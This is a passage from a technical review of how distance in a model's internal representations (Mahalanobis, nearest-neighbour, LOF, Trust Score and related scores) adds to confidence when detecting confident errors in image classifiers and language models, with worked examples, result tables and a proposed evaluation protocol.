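Suppose the mean is (0, 0) and the variances are 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2. Their Mahalanobis distances are

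- for (2, 0): √(2²/4 + 0²/0.25) = 1
- for (0, 2): √(0²/4 + 2²/0.25) = 4.

The first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four. Many papers leave out the square root and would report distances of 1 and 16, which rank the points in the same order.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied which directions matter most. They used a classifier trained on small photographs in ten classes and tested whether distance could identify pictures of house numbers as unusual. They sorted the 512 directions in the classifier's representation from most to least variable and divided them into two groups:

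| Directions | AUROC for detecting house numbers | Accuracy at classifying photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 most variable | 0.88 | 94.1% |
| Other 503 | 0.94 | 20.5% |
| All 512 | 0.94 | 94.1% |

Euclidean distance from the mean had an AUROC of 0.89. Mahalanobis distance did better because it gives more weight to directions with little variance, which contribute little to classification. It might therefore provide information that the classifier's confidence does not, and Kamoi and Kobayashi improved detection by combining it with a confidence-based method. But a direction that contributes little to the choice of label may also be of little use in judging whether the label is right.

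They also found that a single mean for all classes did as well as a separate mean for each class. A single mean would suit language models, whose free-text answers have no classes. *Rainproof* (2022) cautions that using a single mean assumes a single cluster, while representations from text generators can form several. If half the reference vectors are at −5 and half at 5, their mean is 0 and their variance is 25. A new case at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while each reference case has a distance of 1. The new case therefore looks more typical than any reference case, even though it is 5 units away from all of them.

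### Subtracting a background distance

Plain Mahalanobis distance has another weakness when a vector has hundreds of dimensions, because small random differences add up. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined a classifier in which only the 120 most variable directions separated ordinary images from unusual ones. The others added about the same amount to both and obscured the difference. Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance,

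RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z),

where both terms are squared distances. MD measures from one class, and MD₀ measures from a background distribution fitted to all classes together. The detector uses the smallest value over the classes.

An invented example shows why subtracting the background distance helps. Suppose one direction is informative and 500 are not. An unusual input has a squared distance of 9 in the informative direction and 480 across the rest, for a total of 489. An ordinary input has 1 and 500, for a total of 501, so it looks farther away. The background distribution differs only in the informative direction, where its variance is nine times as large. The background distances are therefore 481 for the unusual input and about 500.1 for the ordinary one. Subtracting them leaves relative distances of 8 and about 0.9, so the unusual input now has the higher score.

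In the experiment with 120 useful directions, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. It helped less with large pre-trained models that had been trained further on the classification task, and sometimes did slightly worse than the plain distance. Ren, Fort and colleagues suggest that this extra training removes many of the uninformative features.

Language models need a different background because their outputs don't belong to classes. Ren, Luo and colleagues used C4, a large collection of English web text. For answers, they fitted the background to text their model had generated from C4. The relative distance is negative when a case is closer to the reference set than to the background, and positive when it is closer to the background. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC of the input score rose from 0.65 with the plain distance to 0.83 with the relative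 one.

### Distance to neighbors

A detector can avoid means altogether by storing the reference vectors and looking for the nearest ones. The average distance to the k nearest neighbors is

d_k(z) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖z − z₍ᵢ₎‖,

where z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th nearest reference vector. If the three nearest vectors are at distances 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3. Xiong and colleagues use k = 10 and convert the average to exp(−d_k), a "proximity" that falls from 1 toward 0 as distance grows. Sun and colleagues use only the distance to the k-th neighbor, which would be 6 in this example. They found that the two versions performed about equally.

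Scaling every vector to length 1 mattered much more. Ordinary images often produce longer vectors than unusual ones, so two ordinary images can be far apart even when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. On Sun and colleagues' large image benchmark, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, scaling cut the share of unusual images accepted from about 99% to 38%. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the same step consistently improved Mahalanobis distance across 44 image models. Mahalanobis distance assumes that the vectors follow normal distributions with a shared covariance, and large differences in length violate that assumption.

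A single distance threshold can still fail if some topics have many more reference cases than others. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF* (2000), describe a dense cluster with one outlier just outside it and a second cluster that is much sparser. Any threshold low enough to catch the outlier also flags the members of the sparse cluster. Their local outlier factor compares a case's density with that of its neighbors, in three steps. For a case A and a neighbor B, the reachability distance is

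reach_k(A, B) = max{distance from B to its k-th neighbor, d(A, B)}.

Taking the larger value reduces random variation among cases very close to B. The local density of A is the inverse of its average reachability distance to its k neighbors:

lrd_k(A) = 1 / [average of reach_k(A, B) over the neighbors B].

The local outlier factor is then

LOF_k(A) = [average of lrd_k(B) over the neighbors B] / lrd_k(A).

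A local outlier factor near 1 means a case is about as isolated as its neighbors, and higher values mean it is more isolated. If reachability distances are about 1 in a dense group and 5 in a sparse one, a case 3 units from its neighbors in the dense group has a factor of about 3, while a case 5 units from its neighbors in the sparse group has a factor of about 1. Plain distance would rank the second case as more isolated.

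*ARES* (2022) explains that the method assumes anomalies lie in sparse regions, which may not be true of confident errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors cluster in blind spots. If they do, and the reference set includes some of these errors without marking them as wrong, a new error of the same kind could have a factor near 1.

### Comparing distances to right and wrong cases

The scores so far measure how unusual a case is, without asking whether the model's output fits its location. Trust Score does ask this. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define it as

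Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

The Trust Score method first removes a fraction of the cases in each class, those in the sparsest regions, because they may be outliers. It then measures the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining case in each class. If a classifier labels a picture "cat" when the nearest cat is 4 units away and the nearest dog is 2, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. A low Trust Score is suspicious, unlike a low distance score.

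Jiang and colleagues tested the score on finding misclassified examples, which is closer to the problem of confident errors than detecting unusual images is. On five small datasets with relatively few dimensions, it identified errors more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did, for three kinds of classifier. The advantage shrank as one network became more accurate. On larger image datasets, the score added little or nothing to confidence, and the result on the one with 100 classes was essentially negative. The mathematical guarantee is only that, under certain assumptions, a low score means the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier, which can also be wrong.

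Jiang and colleagues group their reference cases by true label, whether or not the classifier labeled them correctly. For free-text answers, a company could instead group cases by whether its reviewers found the answer correct or wrong. If the model behaves similarly on similar inputs, closeness to a correct answer should lower suspicion and closeness to a verified error should raise it, because whatever caused the error may also affect its neighbors.

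Three invented answers show what is lost when the groups are merged or the errors are thrown away:

| New answer | Distance to nearest correct case | Distance to nearest error | Distance with groups merged | Error distance / correct distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Merging the groups makes Q look as safe as P, even though Q's nearest neighbor is an error. Measuring distance only from correct cases makes Q and R look equally suspicious, even though Q resembles a known error and R resembles no verified case. The ratio is different for all three, but it would also be 1 for an answer 1 unit from both groups, so the company should keep both distances as well as the ratio.

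The ratio has its own bias when a model is usually right, because reviewers will have collected far fewer errors than correct answers. The nearest error will therefore tend to be farther away, which makes new answers look safer than they are.

### How many cases each method needs

The number of cases people can verify limits which distance formulas a company can use. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. A covariance matrix for vectors of that size has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and inverting it requires at least 4,097 reference vectors, which would still give a poor estimate. Five hundred verified answers with one vector each are therefore too few for an ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The relative version doesn't solve this, and *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to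 estimate.

Using a vector for every token helps because 500 answers of 20 tokens each then provide 10,000 vectors. Tokens from the same answer are related, so these vectors contain less information than 10,000 independent cases would. When Vazhentsev and colleagues combined token-level distances across layers, 200–500 labeled answers worked almost as well as 2,000–5,000 on most datasets.

Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions. For their larger image datasets, Jiang and colleagues reduced each vector to 20 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. A 20-dimensional covariance matrix has only 210 distinct entries. But this reduction would discard the directions with the least variance, which were the most useful for detecting unusual images in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment.

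Neighbor methods don't need a covariance matrix, so they can run with few cases. Sun and colleagues' method performed almost as well with a random 1% of the training images and k reduced from 1,000 to 10. But that 1% still contained more than 10,000 images, far more than most companies could have people check. If a few hundred verified answers are spread over many topics, even the nearest one may have little to do with a new question.

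## Whether distance adds to confidence in classifiers

Researchers have tested distance most thoroughly on image classifiers, whose answers are plainly right or wrong and for which there are public datasets with tens of thousands of labeled images. Many of these tests report an AUROC for distance alone. That number can look good even if distance tells a reviewer nothing that confidence doesn't. Take 200 invented outputs, half of them near the reference set and half far from it:

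| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 80 outputs, 8 wrong | 20 outputs, 10 wrong |
| Far | 20 outputs, 2 wrong | 80 outputs, 40 wrong |

The far half contains 42 of the 60 errors, and distance has an AUROC of 0.64, but only because the model is less confident in the far outputs. A confidence-matched comparison shows that near and far outputs have the same error rate, which is 10% at confidence 0.9 and 50% at confidence 0.5. A reviewer who checked the 100 least confident outputs would find 50 errors, and knowing the distances too would not help.

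Some studies instead combine distance and confidence into one score and check whether its AUROC is higher than that of confidence alone. An improvement on fresh data is good evidence that distance adds something, because rescaling confidence without changing its order leaves its AUROC the same. A drop is much weaker evidence that distance adds nothing. It means the method combined the two badly, since the best possible combination could always ignore distance. Neither result shows whether the change comes from confident errors or from errors that a confidence check would catch anyway.

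### Matching near and far images

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues ran a matched comparison on 504 public classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured each image's average distance to its ten nearest neighbors in held-out validation data. That reference set included images the classifier got wrong as well as ones it got right. For each classifier, they then took these steps:

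1. Sort the images by distance into five groups of equal size, and keep the nearest and farthest groups.
2. Draw 10,000 images from the near group, and find the far image with the closest confidence to each.
3. Do the same in reverse, starting from 10,000 far images.
4. Discard any pair whose confidences differ by more than 0.05.
5. Pool the near images and the far images, and compare the accuracy of the two pools.

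The "bias index" is the near pool's accuracy minus the far pool's. It is 0 if distance adds nothing to confidence and positive if far images are wrong more often than equally confident near ones. Most of the classifiers had a positive index. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for over 80% of them, and for 72% after a correction for the number of tests.

Xiong and colleagues found that confidence falls with distance, but accuracy falls faster. Temperature scaling hardly changed this. It divides a classifier's raw scores by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy as well as possible on labeled data. Because near and far images get the same constant, the method can lower confidence overall but can't lower it more for far images.

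The bias index also tended to be larger for more accurate models. Among those, transformers, the type of network most language models use, had a larger index than convolutional networks, an older design for images. These were the models available in 2023, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but it has two gaps. With 20,000 images in each pool and an accuracy of about 80%, a difference of 0.8 percentage points would be significant, so a significant difference may be too small to be useful. The true threshold may be somewhat higher, because one image can be the closest match for several others. The index also pools all levels of confidence, so a large difference among images with confidence around 0.6 could make it positive even if distance were uninformative for images with confidence above 0.95.

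### Correcting confidence for distance

Ordinary measures of calibration miss this problem. The usual one, expected calibration error (ECE), groups outputs by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Xiong and colleagues proposed a version that also groups outputs by distance, the proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE). With c for confidence and d for distance, the two are

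ECE = average of |P(correct | c) − c|

PIECE = average of |P(correct | c, d) − c|.

In their example, a classifier always reports a confidence of 0.7 but is right on 90% of near inputs and 50% of far ones. Its ECE is |0.7 − 0.7| = 0, while its PIECE is ½ · |0.9 − 0.7| + ½ · |0.5 − 0.7| = 0.2. The classifier is too cautious on near inputs and too confident on far ones, and these errors cancel out in the ECE.

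In practice, PIECE is computed by sorting outputs into 15 groups by confidence and splitting each into 10 by distance. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a more general measure that allows any grouping, including by features other than distance. But more groups mean fewer outputs in each, so chance alone produces some measured calibration error. With 25,000 test images, each of the 150 groups has about 167. If a group's confidence and true accuracy are both 0.9, its measured accuracy will differ from 0.9 by about 1.9 percentage points on average. A small gap between PIECE and ECE is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

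To correct a classifier's confidence, Xiong and colleagues use labeled cases in one of two ways. The simpler one works as follows:

1. Compute the confidence and distance of each labeled case.
2. Sort the cases into a grid by confidence and distance.
3. In each cell of the grid, compute the accuracy and the average confidence.
4. For a new output, find its cell and add part of the difference between the two:

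new confidence = c + λ · (accuracy in cell − average confidence in cell).

With λ = 1, confidence in the example would go from 0.7 to 0.5 for the far inputs and from 0.7 to 0.9 for the near ones. Xiong and colleagues use λ = 0.5 because a cell with few cases gives an unreliable estimate of accuracy. This changes the confidence to 0.6 for the far inputs and 0.8 for the near ones.

The second way replaces the grid with smooth densities. It estimates how common each combination of confidence and distance is among correct cases, f₁(c, d), and among wrong ones, f₀(c, d). Bayes' rule then gives

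P(correct | c, d) = f₁ / (f₁ + f₀ · r),

where r is the number of wrong cases divided by the number of correct ones. In the example, 70% of cases are correct and 30% are wrong, so r is 0.43. Far cases make up 36% of the correct cases and 83% of the wrong ones. The formula gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.83 · 0.43), which is 0.5, the true accuracy of the far group.

The benefit of the density correction is clearest in a text classifier that sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic. After temperature scaling, the classifier's ECE was only 0.50 percentage points, but its PIECE was 2.22. The correction lowered the PIECE to 1.34 and left the ECE almost the same, at 0.42. The correction can also do harm when inputs change. Xiong and colleagues fitted it on photographs, then tested it on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same categories as ImageNet. Adding it to the best existing method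 lowered the PIECE from 4.24 to 2.73 but raised the ECE from 0.28 to 1.22.

These measurements of calibration don't show how many more errors a reviewer would find. The corrections also used many labels, 25,000 for ImageNet. With 500 verified cases, even a three-by-three grid would have only about 55 cases in each cell.

### Confidence and typicality

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, reached a similar conclusion with a different distance. They call an input atypical if the training data has few examples like it, and define atypicality as

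a(x) = −max over classes y of log P(x | y).

For classifiers, they estimate P(x | y) by fitting a normal distribution to each class in the last layer before the label, with one covariance matrix for all classes. Apart from constants, the negative log of the highest class density is half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The training data are the reference set.

Combining typicality with confidence gives four kinds of output. Yuksekgonul and colleagues illustrate them with pictures that a classifier has to label:

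| | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Probably reliable, such as an ordinary golden retriever | Possibly overconfident, such as a toy hog |
| Low confidence | Ambiguous, such as a picture that could be a hog or a comic book | Untrustworthy, such as an origami hog |

A confidence check would already flag both kinds of low-confidence output for review. Typicality helps find confident errors only if it distinguishes between the two high-confidence cases, the golden retriever and the toy hog.

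To test this, they sorted outputs into a grid by confidence and atypicality, then subtracted accuracy from average confidence in each cell. Within the same range of confidence, atypical inputs had lower accuracy and the classifier was more overconfident on them. Atypical inputs might sit at the lower end of each range, which alone could explain their lower accuracy, and the subtraction corrects for this. The pattern was similar when they measured atypicality by the average distance to the five nearest training examples instead of with normal distributions.

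For ResNet-152, a large image classifier, the expected calibration error (ECE) on ImageNet rose from 0.029 in the most typical fifth of images to 0.084 in the most atypical fifth. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.014 and 0.037. Letting the temperature depend on atypicality brought them to 0.016 and 0.026 instead, so nearly all of the advantage of this correction was on atypical images. On photographs of skin conditions, the same kind of correction improved accuracy and calibration for every skin-tone group without using information about skin tone.

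They found a similar pattern with Alpaca-7B, a language model they used to classify movie reviews, questions and news articles. For that model, however, they measured atypicality as the negative log-probability of the prompt, not as a distance between representations.

They also proved a theorem about when atypical inputs lead to overconfidence. It makes these assumptions:

- Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.
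- There are two labels, and the probability that the label is 1 is σ(β · x), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β is a fixed vector.
- The classifier estimates β by logistic regression on n examples, so it has exactly the right form.
- β is short enough, which means that the inputs predict the labels only weakly.
- n is large, and d is a fixed fraction of n.

Atypicality is then ‖x‖²/2, which grows with distance from the center of the data. The theorem covers inputs that the classifier assigns to one label with probability above ½ (the same result holds for the other label). If we divide these inputs into groups from most to least typical, the average overconfidence is never negative and is larger in each group than in the one before. The difference between groups grows with fewer training examples.

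The theorem averages over all the confidences in a group, so it doesn't compare inputs with the same confidence. Inputs far from the center also tend to get more extreme confidences, which could account for some of the difference. But the same setup suggests why a difference would appear even between inputs matched on confidence. The classifier's confidence depends only on the part of x that lies along its estimate of β. The true probability also depends on the part of β that the estimate missed, and for two inputs with the same confidence, that part matters more for the one farther from the center. The farther input's true probability therefore tends to be closer to ½ than its confidence.

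In this setup, overconfidence comes entirely from too little data. The white dog in Lakkaraju and colleagues' example is a different case, because that classifier learned from biased data and relies on the wrong feature. The theorem assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, which excludes such errors, so the theorem gives no reason to expect distance to find them.

### A negative result on CIFAR-10

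*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested whether distance helps when a classifier already has a good confidence score. The classifier was ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 92.9%.

His reference set is closer to a set of verified cases than those of the two earlier studies. He took 1,000 labeled images that the classifier had not trained on and kept the 931 it classified correctly. For the distance score, he measured how far a new image was from the mean of its predicted class, after scaling each dimension by its standard deviation. He also used two confidence scores, the probability of the top label and the entropy of all ten probabilities. He then combined the scores into an estimated probability of error, using logistic regression fitted on another 1,000 images.

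| Score | AUROC | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted images | Errors in the 8,000 most trusted images | Errors in the 9,000 most trusted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-label probability | 0.923 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 98 | 281 |
| Both confidence scores | 0.924 | 8 | 99 | 282 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

Adding distance to the two confidence scores lowered the AUROC by 0.042 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049). The interval accounts for variation in the choice of test images but not between training runs, because Gogulapati trained the classifier only once. The harm was greatest among the images rated most likely to be correct. The top 5,000 contained 8 errors when rated by the two confidence scores alone and 34 when distance was added.

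He then chose thresholds that, with 95% confidence, would keep the error rate among accepted images to at most 5%. The share of test images each score could accept depended on how many labeled images he used to choose the threshold:

| Score | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All three | None | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance | None | None | 62.0% |

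With 1,000 labels, 2.05% of the images accepted using entropy were wrong, compared with 2.21% using all three scores. With 250 labels, meeting the target required accepting at least 171 of the labelled images without an error, which neither score that used distance could do. A company with few verified cases would therefore have been better off without this distance score, at least for accepting as many outputs as possible.

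### How both findings can hold

Gogulapati did not compare near and far images that had the same confidence. His AUROC covers all 708 errors. Ranking the images by entropy already put 700 of those errors in the less confident half, so a perfect distance score could have removed at most eight errors from the more confident half. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and leaves more room for improvement.

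The lower AUROC of the combined score doesn't show that distance contains no new information, because a combination that ignored distance would have matched confidence alone. Gogulapati suggests one untested explanation, that noise in the distances reordered the confident images. His published coefficients support this. Suppose the classifier gives one image a top probability of 0.999 and another 0.9999, with the rest in each case on a single other class. The first image has ten times as much probability left for other labels, but because most images have a confidence close to 1, that difference changes the combined score by only 0.058 on its log-odds scale. One standard deviation of distance changes it by 0.588, so a tenth of a standard deviation is enough to reverse the order of the two images.

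The distance was also a simple one that ignored correlations between dimensions and treated each class as a single cluster. Gogulapati did not test nearest neighbors, the full Mahalanobis distance or Trust Score, and did not test images from a different distribution.

A real difference between near and far images can also be too small to matter much in a ranking of all errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 images a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 92% of the near half and 88% of the far half. With enough images, a test like that of Xiong and colleagues would easily detect the difference. But a reviewer who checked the far half would find 60 of the 100 errors, compared with about 50 in a random half, and distance would have an AUROC of only 0.56 within the group.

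### What part of distance is new

Later work has not settled how large the effect is. In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025) assume proximity bias exists and try to remove it, without repeating the matched comparison. They require a classifier's probabilities to be close to the mix of true labels among an input's neighbors, with nearer neighbors counting more. This requirement uses information that distance alone leaves out, since two equally isolated inputs can have very different neighbors. They trained an additional network to meet it, and that network had the lowest average local calibration error on all three datasets. However, on a dataset with at most 600 images per class, a much simpler method nearly matched the network's worst-case error. They attribute this to the small number of images per class, which would be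 an even greater problem with a few hundred verified cases.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, come closer to showing what distance adds. They built distance scores from different components and measured each score alone and combined with confidence. Measuring distance from the predicted class instead of from all the data raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone, but only by about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence. They explain that a classifier's confidence already reflects how well an input fits its predicted class, so a distance that measures the same fit adds little. Gogulapati's distance to the class mean largely measures that fit.

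Their own method, CANARY, first removes the directions in which the representation varies most. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the remaining directions the most useful for detecting unusual images, which left open whether they could help find errors. CANARY tests this as follows:

1. Take the training images that the classifier labeled correctly as the reference set.
2. Remove the 512 most variable directions from each representation and keep the rest, called the residual.
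3. Measure the distance from a new image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbor in the predicted class.
4. Convert the distance and the confidence to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
5. Combine the two as w · log(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) · log(distance percentile), where smaller distances get higher percentiles.

Shin and Kim chose w on ordinary validation images and then tested the method on altered or unusual ones. They used 77 test conditions for each of five models, including blurred photographs, artistic renditions and natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. These are the average AUROCs for three of the models:

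| Model | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbors | Trust Score | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.4231 | 0.4939 | 0.8262 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8070 | 0.5251 | 0.8357 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.7756 | 0.6837 | 0.8073 | 0.8406 |

Each of the three distance scores did worse alone than confidence, and two of them did worse than chance on ViT-B/16. CANARY beat confidence on all three models, but by less than 0.01. It matched or improved on confidence's AUROC in 379 of the 385 combinations of model and test condition, and the largest drop was 0.0002. Adjusting confidence without changing the order in which it ranks predictions cannot raise its AUROC, so these gains are evidence that the residual contains information that confidence lacks.

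The gains were larger for models whose confidence ranked errors less well. CANARY improved two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same initial training, by 0.42 percentage points for the one whose confidence ranked errors less well and 0.08 for the other. The gains were also larger on unusual natural images than on digitally altered ones. Both patterns fit Gogulapati's result, since his classifier had a strong confidence score and he tested it on ordinary images. The percentiles may also have helped, because they spread out the confident images that his combination squeezed together.

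But Shin and Kim ranked all errors together, so their results don't show how much of the small gain comes from confident errors. Their reference set also contained far more examples than people could verify by hand in most applications.

### A decisive test

A better test would look only at confident outputs, use a small verified reference set, and measure how many additional errors people find. It could work like this:

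1. **Separate the data.** Keep the verified reference cases, the cases for choosing settings, and the test cases apart. Choose the layer, the distance formula and the number of neighbors before looking at any test labels.
2. **Select confident outputs.** Set a threshold in advance, such as 0.95, and keep only test outputs above it.
3. **Match closely on confidence.** Pair each far output with a near one, and use each output only once. The limit of 0.05 that Xiong and colleagues used is too loose here, because it would allow a pair with confidences of 0.95 and 0.999. If those confidences are accurate, the first output is 50 times as likely to be wrong as the second. Matching on the log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), avoids this.
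4. **Check the answers blind.** Have people judge both outputs in each pair without seeing the confidence or the distance.
5. **Compare the error rates.** Report the far error rate minus the near one with an interval, both overall and for separate ranges of confidence.
6. **Test whether verification matters.** Repeat the comparison with distances from an equally large random sample of unchecked cases. If the results are the same, the reference set is only showing which inputs are unusual, and there is no reason to pay people to verify it for this purpose.
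7. **Measure the practical gain.** On a fresh random sample of confident outputs, give reviewers a fixed number to check and count the errors they find when ranking by confidence alone and when ranking by both signals.
8. **Repeat under other conditions.** Train the classifier several times, and test it on both ordinary data and data from a different distribution.

The number of pairs needed depends on how rare confident errors are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 8% at the usual 5% significance level, people would have to check about 550 outputs in each group. If the rates were 1% and 2%, they would have to check about 2,300 in each.

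## Whether distance finds errors in language models

A language model produces free text, so there is no predicted class to measure distance from, and distance performed poorly in early tests. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) tested distance scores on two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, with seven datasets of questions, translations and summaries. They used LM-Polygraph, a software package for scoring a model's uncertainty in many ways, and set aside 1,000 training cases for each dataset to fit the distance scores.

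On answers of 7 to 24 characters, Mahalanobis distance had a prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) of −0.48, far worse than random rejection, while the probability the model gave to its whole answer had a PRR of 0.67. At other lengths, distance had a PRR between −0.23 and 0.12. Relative Mahalanobis distance stayed between −0.14 and 0.14 at every length. One hybrid of distance and probability was among the five best methods on question answering, but so was probability alone.

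### Measuring the distance of each token

Vazhentsev and colleagues used the same software but measured each token's distance from the tokens of answers the model got right. They averaged these distances at each layer. Because distances at different layers are highly correlated, they compressed the averages from all layers to ten numbers with principal component analysis, then combined those into one score using a linear regression fitted on labeled answers.

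Another version uses the probability of the whole answer as an eleventh input to the regression. Both versions add 5–8% to the time the model needs to answer, while methods that compare five samples add 315–700%.

Vazhentsev and colleagues first tried distance without the regression, on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. When they averaged an answer's token representations and measured one distance for the whole answer, the PRR was usually close to zero or negative. Whole-answer distance ranked answers usefully only on GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, and even there it did no better than probability. Token-level distances did better than whole-answer distance.

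Restricting the reference answers to correct ones raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This is the best available evidence that checking the reference cases is worth the effort. The test is imperfect because the unfiltered set was larger as well as less accurate, and because automatic measures, rather than people, checked the answers.

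The table gives the PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B with the regression, using relative Mahalanobis distance:

| Dataset | Probability alone | Distances alone | Distances and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| GSM8k (math) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MedQUAD (medicine) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
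| SciQ (science) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| CoQA (conversations) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| XSum (news summaries) | −0.128 | 0.181 | 0.179 |

For each model, the regression with both inputs beat probability alone on eight of the eleven datasets when quality was measured by accuracy or factual agreement.

The gain on MMLU is by far the largest, but it did not appear in Gemma, where probability alone had a PRR of 0.784 and adding the distances lowered it slightly to 0.769. So the distances seem to have made up for an unusually weak probability score in Llama. Shin and Kim saw a similar pattern in image classifiers, where distance helped most when confidence ranked errors poorly.

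Combining distance with probability can also work worse than using either alone. On SciQ, the regression on Llama's answers had a PRR of 0.385 when it used only plain, rather than relative, distances. Probability alone had a PRR of 0.582, but adding it to the regression lowered the regression's PRR to 0.178.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried to find false claims within longer texts by Mistral 7B. The regression on distances had an AUROC of 0.647. A stronger probability score, based on whether the model's alternative words would have changed the claim's meaning, had 0.716. Two ways of combining them reached 0.739 and 0.750, so distance improved detection here too, though much less than on MMLU.

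### What the regression learns from error labels

These results support the hypothesis less than they appear to, because the regression can give a layer a negative weight, so that a larger distance at that layer counts as evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose wrong answers tend to be 2 units farther from the reference set than correct ones at layer 10 and 2 units nearer at layer 25. These differences cancel when the two distances are added, but a regression trained on labeled errors can subtract one distance from the other and get a difference of 4. It would then detect errors well, even though wrong answers are no farther from the reference set overall.

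The scores without a regression are a more direct test, because a larger distance always means more suspicion. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that the regression often matched or beat distance at the best single layer, which suggests that ordinary distance carries a good part of the signal. But identifying the best layer also requires labels.

Labels can also improve a score without distance. On XSum, probability had a negative PRR, so the model's more probable summaries tended to be worse. A regression given only that probability and some labeled summaries would learn to reverse the ranking, but Vazhentsev and colleagues did not include that baseline. Some of the gain on XSum may therefore come from the labels alone. The same may be true of PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions on which probability also had a negative PRR for both models.

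A probe learns to predict errors from a model's representations, using error labels but no distances. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one called SAPLMA, a small neural network that takes the representation at one layer as input. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared SAPLMA with their regression on relative distances. The regression had the higher PRR on eight of eleven datasets for Llama but only five of eleven for Gemma. So when labels are available, converting representations into distances has no consistent advantage over using the representations directly.

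*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows how much labels can matter. On 200 held-out problems, a method that looked for a pattern in the model's representations without labels had an AUROC of 0.718, and agreement among five samples had 0.823. A probe trained on the same representations with labels had 0.953, and one trained on labeled attempts at 20 problems did about as well. The result varied between models, though, and for one with 7 billion parameters the probe's AUROC was 0.669.

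We can learn little from such figures about what representations add to a good confidence score. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested this by combining the information available from a model's output into one strong baseline, then adding the model's internal representations. The AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared their combined score with many individual methods, but they used a single probability as the confidence score to which they added distances. Distances might have added less to a stronger score. The larger gain that Li, Ma and Wang found on multiple-choice questions does agree with Vazhentsev and colleagues' result for Llama on MMLU.

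### New kinds of question and small numbers of labels

A company's users will ask questions unlike the ones its reviewers have checked. To imitate this, Vazhentsev and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, trained on 400 cases from each of the others, and tested on the one left out. The regression with distances and probability usually got worse. Its PRR fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA and from 0.575 to 0.304 on MedQUAD, in both cases below that of probability alone. SAPLMA had PRRs close to zero on several datasets and −0.097 on MMLU.

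A hybrid score held up better and had the best average rank of the eight methods they tested this way. It treats an answer differently depending on the regression's distance-based score:

- If that score is below a threshold, the hybrid ranks the answer by its probability and ignores distance.
- If the score is above the threshold, the hybrid takes a weighted average of the answer's rank by probability and its rank by the distance-based score.

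Vazhentsev and colleagues chose the thresholds and the weight on labeled data. On the datasets they had left out, the scores were:

| Test dataset | Probability alone | Hybrid | Regression with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.770 | 0.681 |
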